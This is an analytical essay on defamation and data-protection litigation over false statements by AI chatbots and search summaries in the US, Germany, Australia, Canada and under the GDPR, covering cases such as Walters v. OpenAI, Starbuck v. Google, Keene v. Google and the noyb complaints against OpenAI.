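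Cason also found that OpenAI was not at fault. Walters had argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would produce false statements. Cason replied that this "would impose a standard of strict liability, not negligence", because OpenAI would then be liable for every error however careful it had been. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters offered no contrary evidence. Walters also could not recover damages, because he admitted that the answer had not harmed him. He could not claim punitive damages because he had not first asked for a retraction.

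The ruling on actual malice depended partly on Walters's status as a limited-purpose public figure, which Cason based on his work as a commentator. Walters had argued that the only relevant controversy was embezzlement at the foundation, which ChatGPT had made up, and that a defendant can't turn somebody into a public figure by inventing a scandal about them. His argument matters beyond this case because models tend to invent roles for people that fit what they are known for. If courts treat a made-up crime as part of a person's public work whenever it has a similar setting, more claimants will have to prove actual malice.

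In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, law professor Goldman calls the lawsuit "terrible" and says courts can learn only a little from it. If warnings were always enough to defeat a claim, no plaintiff could win such a case. Goldman also points out that OpenAI, as the biggest company in the field, more or less sets the industry standard that the court used to judge it. The law firm Haynes Boone adds that the decision came from a single trial court and that its facts are unlikely to recur. Most people who read a false accusation don't have the real court document to compare it with.

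### Battle v. Microsoft and Starbuck v. Meta

Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, has nearly the same name as Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing displayed text that introduced the educator as "The Aerospace Professor" and continued, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison." The word "however" joined true statements about two men into a false statement about the educator, an error called entity conflation.

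Battle sued Microsoft for $25 million in July 2023. In October 2024 the court sent the dispute to private arbitration and put the lawsuit on hold. The court did not decide whether a company is liable when each fact in an answer is true of someone, but the answer combines facts about different people.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025. He said that its chatbot had falsely stated that he took part in the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, and that he had repeatedly told Meta about the error. He also said the chatbot had linked him to Holocaust denial. The parties settled that August, and Meta reportedly agreed to hire him as a consultant on political bias in its AI. Because there was no ruling, the case shows only that notifying a company of an error can give a claimant some bargaining power.

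### Wolf River Electric v. Google

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company with about 200 employees, sued Google in March 2025 because an AI Overview had stated that the company was "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit existed. Wolf River says the pages Google cited did not support the statement, which suggests that the error arose while the software was assembling its answer. It is unclear from published accounts whether the software mixed up Wolf River with another company or made up the lawsuit.

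This case follows Volokh's second route. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts after seeing the claim, and Quinn Emanuel puts the documented cancellations at hundreds of thousands of dollars. Wolf River seeks between $110 million and $210 million, so most of that sum would have to come from other kinds of harm. If the court treats Wolf River as a private figure, the company will probably need to prove only negligence.

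Much of the dispute so far has been about which court should hear it. Google moved the case to federal court, but in January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota state court. A trial could test how a court treats a false answer that ordinary readers believed and acted on, a question Walters did not test.

### Starbuck v. Google

Starbuck's October 2025 lawsuit against Google covers 22 statements that he says Google's AI products generated between 14 August and 17 October that year. Several were accusations of sexual assault, including of a minor. Others described a criminal record, a fictitious ex-wife who accused him of stalking, and a conviction for shooting a man in the leg. Google has not argued that any of the statements is true.

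On 24 July 2026, a Delaware judge denied Google's motion to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Adams (2026) made clear that the decision was about the complaint, not the evidence. At this stage, a Delaware court accepts the claimant's allegations and considers only whether the claim could succeed. Google accepted, for the purposes of its motion, that an AI system's output can be defamatory, so Adams did not have to decide that.

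Google argued that Starbuck hadn't said who received the statements or in what circumstances. Starbuck cited two people who had approached him about such claims, one of whom believed Starbuck had taken part in the Capitol attack. He also cited output from Google's chatbot stating that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that Starbuck couldn't call the chatbot a habitual liar and then rely on its output. Adams held that the figure might be right and that she had to give Starbuck the benefit of the doubt.

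Adams took the same approach to another of the chatbot's answers that described a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whom Google's executives dislike. Google suggested that manipulative prompts had produced the answer. Adams called Starbuck's theory "sensational" but would not reject it before the parties had exchanged evidence.

Both answers are poor evidence of the facts they describe. A chatbot generates statements about its own design and users in the same way as its other statements. It couldn't have counted the users unless Google had connected it to the relevant records, so the precise figure is probably made up. The answer about bias may itself be a misattribution that credits Google's staff with a motive none of them has expressed. Google's records should show how many people received the statements, and its engineers can testify about the design.

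Starbuck has stronger evidence of notice. He complained publicly in 2023 and 2024 about false statements by Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, and corresponded with a Google employee. He then wrote to Google, whose legal department received the letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements came after those letters. The timing matters because courts normally judge fault at the moment of publication, so a complaint made afterwards can't show what the company knew when it published.

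However, the court hasn't seen the letters and doesn't know which false statements they listed. Most of the 22 statements seem to be made up, because the details kept changing and Starbuck says the chatbot also made up sources for them. Google would have learned from a letter about a false accusation of assault that its chatbot was making up crimes about Starbuck, though not that it would later accuse him of shooting somebody. Google could then have blocked such answers, though this would also have blocked some true ones.

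The claim about the Capitol attack recurred more consistently. Google's AI produced it on four separate days in August 2025, and Meta's chatbot had produced it earlier. The two companies' models may have learned it from the same text, though no one has shown that a web page made the accusation first. Both models could also have generated it based on Starbuck's politics. By August, Google's AI might have learned the association from news reports about his lawsuit against Meta, even though those reports described the accusation as false.

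Adams also distinguished the case from Walters, in which the Georgia court had ruled after seeing evidence of what Riehl read and believed. Adams had no evidence of which warnings Google's users saw. Delaware law requires proof only that a reader would understand the statement as defamatory, not that a reader believed it. A Delaware claimant could therefore succeed even if the reader was as sceptical as Riehl.

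Starbuck still has to prove actual malice, since both sides accept for now that he is a public figure. This means showing that the people at Google responsible for these answers knew they were false or were reckless about whether they were true. Adams noted that there is little case law on who those people are when software writes the statement, and she would not rule out that they include Google's legal department.

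### Keene v. Google

James Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and then worked as an FBI informant in prison, gathering evidence against a suspected serial killer, Larry Hall. He later had his conviction expunged, and his memoir became the television series *Black Bird*. In May and June 2025, people who searched Google for his net worth saw AI Overviews stating that he was serving life without parole, in one case for murdering three women.

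The Overviews cited Wikipedia for the false statements, which made it look as though somebody had checked them, but the linked page did not contain them. Keene and Hall don't share a name, as the two Battles do, but any account of the story discusses both men, so the software had probably merged them.

On 14 September 2026 Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in Illinois, let Keene proceed with his claims about three of four Overviews. He didn't allow the claim about the fourth, which said that Keene "was convicted of drug trafficking" and was much closer to the truth than the others. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reprints much of the ruling.

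Google argued that its disclaimer showed the Overviews were not statements of fact. Durkin set this argument aside for now, because Keene's lawyer had run test searches and seen no disclaimer. Google also argued that users could check the linked article. Durkin disagreed that a link to correct information makes up for a false summary. He thought citations make readers more likely to trust the summary and less likely to look further.

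That reasoning limits how much Walters can help companies that put AI answers in search results. Riehl chose to use a chatbot and received several signs that its answer was unreliable. Durkin wrote that someone who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into Google "is seeking factual information, not AI work product." Durkin's ruling also carries a little more weight than the one in Delaware, because federal courts require a claim to be plausible, not merely possible. But it too addresses only the complaint, and Google can raise its disclaimer again once there is evidence of what users saw.

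Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he says that on 15 June 2026, a year after Google had apologised for the error, an Overview still described him as serving a life sentence. He also cites newer statements, including one from 27 September, after the ruling, that called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". Google had not responded by mid-October.

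As a limited-purpose public figure, Keene also has to prove actual malice, but his evidence of notice is better than Starbuck's in one respect. He says he complained to Google in May 2025 about the claim that he was serving a life sentence, and that Google's software repeated it the following year. If he proves this, Google can't say it had no way to predict the error. It could still argue that it tried and failed to fix the problem, which would be carelessness at most.

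The amount he is seeking is unclear because the first page of the complaint gives it as at least $2.5 million, and a later passage gives a figure that appears to be $250 million.

### Section 230 and the source of a falsehood

Courts may eventually need to know whether a model copied a false statement or made it up. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability for content "provided by another information content provider", so people defamed in a social media post generally have to sue the person who wrote it, not the platform. The law counts anyone even partly responsible for creating the content as a provider of it.

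If a model invented a statement, no other provider is responsible for it. ChatGPT's accusation against Walters is the clearest example, since no website appears to have made it first. Riehl had asked for a summary of a real lawsuit and had not mentioned embezzlement by Walters, which would weaken a company's argument that the user's prompt produced the statement.

A company is in a much better legal position if its chatbot quotes a false statement from a web page exactly and names the page, which is close to what a search engine does when it displays an extract. A paraphrase is harder to classify because the claim comes from the page but the software generated the wording. If the paraphrase made an accusation worse, for example by changing "under investigation" to "charged", the added part would be the company's own statement.

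Software can combine true statements into a false, defamatory claim that nobody else has made. Bing joined statements from two sources and produced the claim that Battle, the aerospace educator, had gone to prison. Microsoft might have argued that both halves of the answer came from other sources, but neither source contained that claim.

Learned misattributions are the most difficult, because the false claim came from other people but the model no longer contains their pages. Suppose that 900 web pages falsely credit a living scientist with a racist remark, and a chatbot repeats it from its weights. The company could argue that it only passed on what others wrote. The scientist could answer that the model combined many pages into a new sentence and presented it as fact without citing any of them. Both descriptions are technically accurate, so the outcome would depend on how the court interprets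 "provided by another."

The company would also need evidence that the claim came from the web. Finding the remark in its training data would not be enough, and retraining a large model without those pages to test the link would be very expensive. The claimant, who can't normally see the training data, would find it even harder to trace the claim's source. A company that relied on this defence might have to let the other side's experts examine that data.

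No US court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's false statement about a person. None of Google's three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's case relied on Section 230, and Cason did not rely on it in Walters. Quinn Emanuel calls the question unsettled. By contrast, according to UTS (2026), a Munich court held in a preliminary ruling that Google is directly responsible for false AI summaries.

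The nearest American ruling, *Bouck*, concerns advertising. The court let claims against a social media company proceed on the theory that its generative AI tools could make it a "creator" of unlawful content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) stresses that the court accepted the allegations as true at that stage, that its decision doesn't bind other courts, and that an appeals court may never uphold it. A tool that helps advertisers write adverts also differs from a chatbot that answers questions by itself, because the chatbot's company usually has a weaker claim to be passing on somebody else's words.

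Companies have little chance to use Section 230 in the current defamation cases. Keene says the cited Wikipedia page did not contain the claims, Wolf River says much the same about Google's sources, and Starbuck says the sources in his case were made up. If these allegations are correct, the companies can't point to another author for the false statements. That may be why Google left Section 230 out of its motion against Starbuck, though it has not given a reason.

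If courts protect copied statements but not invented ones, companies will have a reason to make chatbots quote their sources exactly and link to them. Readers could then check for errors more easily. But the rule would also leave people with less protection against widely repeated falsehoods, because they would have to sue the people who wrote the original pages, who may be anonymous or too numerous to pursue.

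### Why misquotations rarely lead to lawsuits

Nearly all the disputed statements in the six cases accuse somebody of a crime or other serious misconduct, and none of the cases is mainly about a quotation. The statement closest to a misattributed view linked Starbuck to Holocaust denial, but his suit against Meta settled before either side had to prove where the statement came from. No one has shown in any of the six cases that a model learned the falsehood from its training text.

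Popular misquotations tend to be attributed to dead people such as Einstein and Twain, and in the United States people generally can't sue for defaming the dead. Most of these quotations are also flattering. False quotations can harm living people, but many don't damage their reputations enough to support a claim. For example, a politician whom a chatbot wrongly describes as opposing higher taxes would struggle to show that the mistake was defamatory, even if it lost them votes.

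A false quotation could be defamatory if the words were disgraceful. A chatbot that wrongly attributes a racist remark to a named teacher makes a false statement of fact that could get the teacher fired. The teacher would probably be a private figure and might need to prove only negligence. If the chatbot had learned the quotation from the web, the court would also have to decide whether Section 230 protects a company whose model repeats other people's falsehoods from memory.

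## Defamation and data-accuracy claims outside the United States

In May 2026 a regional court in Munich treated an AI Overview as Google's own statement and ordered the company to stop making the false claims in it (LG München I, 2026). Two related publishing companies had brought the case. The Overview had appeared on 20 January in response to a Google search for the name of their online shop and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggests. According to the Overview, which began with "Yes", the publisher was known for dubious business practices, lured customers into subscription traps, often changed its name and ignored written enquiries.

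The Overview cited a law firm's article that was about another company and didn't mention the publishers. The software had apparently merged facts about different companies. A later version of the Overview included a warning not to confuse the companies.

German law lets people and companies demand an end to a violation of their reputation from whoever causes it, without having to prove fault. Search engines have special protection under a 2018 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice, which requires an operator to act on a search result only after somebody points out an obvious violation. The Munich judges refused to extend this protection to AI Overviews, mainly because the disputed Overview contained claims that were on none of the linked pages. It also had its own wording and structure, including advice on what customers should do. The publishers who brought the case couldn't have sued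 the owners of the linked pages instead, because those owners had never made the false claims.

Google argued that users could check the links. The judges replied that the Overview made sense by itself and gave users no reason to check it, much as a newspaper's front page can mislead people who never read the article inside. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) reports that the judges also said the feature would be much less useful if people had to verify every answer.

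The court did not decide whether Google is responsible for a false Overview before anyone complains, because the publishers had already complained by email and through Google's online form. It held that after a complaint, Google must check for more than obvious violations, because it can compare the Overview with the pages it draws on.

In a statement reprinted in Security Management's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* (2026), Google said it designs AI Overviews "to reflect the information that exists on the web". This is a weak defence of the supposed connection with other companies, which the court found on none of the linked pages. It fits some of the other claims better, for which Google pointed to customer reviews complaining about unfulfilled subscriptions and poor service. But the judges held that Google had to show the damaging factual claims were true, and that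 reviews by unknown users didn't show this. Google had also put the claims in its own words.

A company could therefore be liable in Germany even when its software paraphrases a falsehood from the web. Liability would be less certain if an Overview quoted a false page word for word and named the page. The victim could then sue the page's author, so one of the court's reasons for holding Google responsible would no longer apply.

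The Munich order is an interim injunction that carries fines of up to €250,000 per violation. According to Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026), Google said on 16 June that it disagreed with the ruling and planned to appeal. No decision on an appeal appears to have been published.

### Other German rulings

In September 2026, a court in Aachen followed the Munich reasoning in a case about a doctor who had until recently been a professor at a university hospital. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes how he learned from a colleague what Google's AI Mode produced when someone searched for his name and the German word for being suspended from work. The answer attributed to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits that all involved another former professor. He complained to Google the same day, and Google replied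 that it would take no action. The court banned the statements less than four weeks later.

The Aachen judges thought that Google could easily have found the error by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI. That would be a poor test, because models often change correct answers when challenged, so a changed answer doesn't show that the complaint is justified. Comparing the answer with the linked pages, as the Munich court suggested, is more reliable.

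In September 2025, a Hamburg court issued an order against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI's chatbot Grok had falsely posted on X that taxpayers' money funded Campact, a German campaign group that relies on donations. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement. The post had appeared on Grok's own account, which made it harder for xAI to argue that it was only passing on what others had written.

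Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court described the same kind of software differently. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume maker objected to AI summaries that compared its brands with cheap imitations. Beckmann's *LG Berlin II* (2026) quotes the judges' view that Google doesn't steer the content of these summaries and only creates the technical conditions for presenting what others have written. The law firm Grunecker, in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), presents the two decisions as competing approaches and considers Berlin's closer to how AI search works in practice.

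The Berlin and Munich rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the courts applied different laws. The Berlin court had to decide whether Google had used a trade mark in its own commercial communication, which requires control over that use, while the Munich court had to decide whether Google was responsible for a false statement. The summaries in the Berlin case also seem to have reported comparisons that appeared on other websites, whereas none of the linked pages contained the central claim in the Munich case. A higher court could accept both results, though it would have to settle how much control Google has over what its software writes.

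German law protects people against false quotations even when the words are not defamatory. In 1980 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected a complaint by Erhard Eppler, a politician who denied making a statement that his opponents attributed to him, but it held that the constitution protects people from false attributions that distort the public image they have chosen for themselves. On the same day it ruled in favour of the novelist Heinrich Böll, whom a television commentator had misquoted, and held that freedom of opinion doesn't protect an incorrect quotation. A politician whom a chatbot wrongly described as opposing higher taxes might therefore have a claim in Germany, although an American court would probably find no defamation.

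### Australia and Canada

Brian Hood, the Australian mayor whose name ChatGPT later would not output, was one of the first people to threaten a defamation suit over a chatbot's output. He had exposed a bribery scandal at a company linked to Australia's central bank, but ChatGPT described him as one of the offenders and as having gone to prison. His lawyers wrote to OpenAI in March 2023. He dropped the matter without suing after a newer version of ChatGPT no longer produced the claim.

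True reports about Hood could have caused this error even if no web page accused him, because his name appears in them alongside words such as "bribery" and "guilty".

In December 2025 a First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac because a Google AI Overview had described him as a sex offender. The software had apparently confused him with another man with the same surname. The First Nation apologised to him. The cancellation is strong evidence of harm because the organisers believed what they read and acted on it, unlike the editor in Walters v. OpenAI.

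Canadian defamation law also favours claimants more than American law does. Claimants have to show that the defendant published words about them that would lower their reputation. The court then presumes that the words are false and harmful, and the defendant has to prove a defence, such as truth. The difficult question for a claimant suing an AI company is whether the company counts as a publisher. The highest courts in Canada and Australia have held that merely linking to a defamatory article doesn't normally count as publishing it, but an AI summary that states the accusation itself is much closer to ordinary publication.

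### Accuracy under data protection law

Defamation law protects reputation. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also covers harmless errors, such as a wrong date of birth. The Munich court noted that the GDPR normally takes priority over national law, but didn't apply it because the claimants were companies and the GDPR protects people.

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. This includes quotations attributed to a named person and statements about their political views. Organisations that process personal data must keep it accurate and take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase errors without delay. People can demand the correction of inaccurate data about themselves, and in some circumstances its erasure. Organisations must normally answer these requests within a month. For serious breaches,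 regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

In a May 2024 report on ChatGPT, a group of European data protection authorities said that general warnings about possible errors were helpful but not enough to satisfy the duty of accuracy. Users were likely to take ChatGPT's answers about people as accurate anyway, the group said.

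The right to correction could still be difficult to apply to a disputed quotation. If a politician denies having made a remark, somebody has to find out whether the denial is true. Politicians could also use the law to try to remove real but embarrassing remarks. The GDPR lets people require an organisation to restrict its use of disputed data while it checks the data. It also limits the right to erasure where freedom of expression requires this.

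### Whether a model contains personal data

If a model's weights contain personal data, a person might be able to demand that the company responsible correct the model itself. Otherwise, the duty of accuracy applies only to what goes into the model and what comes out.

Hamburg's data protection authority took the second view in a discussion paper of July 2024. A model breaks text into tokens and stores numerical relationships among them. The authority argued that these tokens don't refer to any individual. It acknowledged that people can sometimes extract training text from a model, but thought this often takes disproportionate effort. It also pointed out that an answer containing a correct fact about someone doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact, since a plausible guess can be right.

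On this view, merely storing a model is not processing personal data, and nobody can demand a correction to its weights. People can still demand corrections to a chatbot's answers. The authority also concluded that a company that trained a model illegally doesn't necessarily break the law by using it.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, rejected such a general rule in a December 2024 opinion and said that regulators must examine each model trained on personal data. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that somebody could extract personal data about the people in its training text directly from the model, or that a user could obtain such data by asking questions, intentionally or not. Regulators have to consider all the methods that people are reasonably likely to use.

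The experiments on memorisation support the Board's caution. Models can reproduce word for word sentences that appear many times in their training data, and it matters little that the sentences are stored as numbers rather than letters. A compressed photograph is also stored as numbers, yet it still shows a particular person. But the Hamburg authority is right that a model's answer about someone is weak evidence of what its weights contain.

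The dispute matters most for learned misattributions. If thousands of web pages attribute a remark to a living scientist who never made it, and a model reliably repeats it when asked, the model fails the Board's test for anonymity and there is a good case that its weights contain the remark as personal data. The case is weaker for a misattribution the model invents, because until someone asks a question, the weights may contain only a tendency to produce stories of that kind. There would then be no stored record to correct, although the answer would still be inaccurate personal data. The weights matter little when a chatbot makes an error by combining search results, because the company can correct the answer and remove the misleading page from the search.

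### The complaints against OpenAI

The Vienna-based privacy group noyb has used the GDPR to challenge OpenAI over ordinary and serious errors. The first complaint, filed with the Austrian data protection authority in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, saying that correction was impossible and that it could block answers to certain questions about the person only by blocking all information about them.

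The second complaint came from Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it described him as a man who had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. Holmen has never been accused of any such crime. The answer was correct about his home town and the number and sex of his children.

noyb searched newspaper archives for a case that the model might have confused with his and didn't find one. That makes invention the most likely explanation, though an archive search can't rule out every possible source. The correct details don't show where the false ones came from, since the model could have learned some of them or guessed.

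noyb filed Holmen's complaint with the Norwegian authority in March 2025. It asked the authority to fine OpenAI and to order the company to delete the false output and adjust the model so that it no longer produced such errors. By then ChatGPT could search the web for information about people, and it no longer described Holmen as a murderer. noyb argued that the false information could still be in the model.

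Questions of jurisdiction have slowed the complaints. The Austrian authority passed the first one to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base, and in March 2025 the Irish authority said it was still handling the case. noyb tried to keep Holmen's complaint in Norway by directing it at OpenAI's American company, arguing that the Irish office doesn't make the decisions about the product. Neither complaint appears to have led to a published decision, so no regulator has yet said what OpenAI must do to correct an error of this kind.

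### What correction could mean

A company can correct a database by changing one entry and checking that the change worked, but editing a language model's weights can damage other information it has stored about the same person. If a regulator ordered a company to delete one claim from the weights, the model might therefore become less accurate about that person. Blocking the person's name instead would also block true statements about them. The European Data Protection Board said that authorities can order a company to erase a whole model that it developed unlawfully. Such an order would be hard to justify for a single false quotation.

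The German courts avoid this problem by banning the statement and letting the company decide how to prevent it. This approach suits chatbots better, because the person who complains cares about what other people read. The company could filter out the claim, give the model a verified statement whenever someone asks about the person, or exclude a misleading page from its search results.

Showing that a correction has worked is harder. The Berlin court noted that Google's software generates a new answer for every query, so the same question may get different answers. Google told the Munich court that the disputed text no longer appeared, but the judges held that the risk of repetition remained because the software could produce the claims again.

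A few clean answers are poor evidence that a chatbot has stopped making a false accusation. Suppose it still makes the accusation in 1 percent of its answers about someone. If the answers are independent, the chance that 50 test questions produce no accusation is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 percent. With 300 questions, the chance falls to about 5 percent. A regulator could reasonably ask a company to run several hundred differently worded questions, both with web search on and with it off. For Holmen, testing with search on would show what most users now see, and testing with it off would show whether the model still tends to invent a crime.

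The company would also have to repeat the test whenever it released a new model. The new model might have learned the false claim from web pages that weren't in the old one's training data, including news reports about the original complaint. A new version can also remove an error, as happened in Hood's case, but he had no way to make sure the next one wouldn't bring it back.

Errors are also harder to correct in models that anyone can download, because the developer can publish a corrected version but can't change the copies that other people already have. In the Hamburg authority's view, whoever runs a chatbot is responsible for its answers, so Holmen might have to send the same request to every company that uses the model, most of which he would never have heard of.
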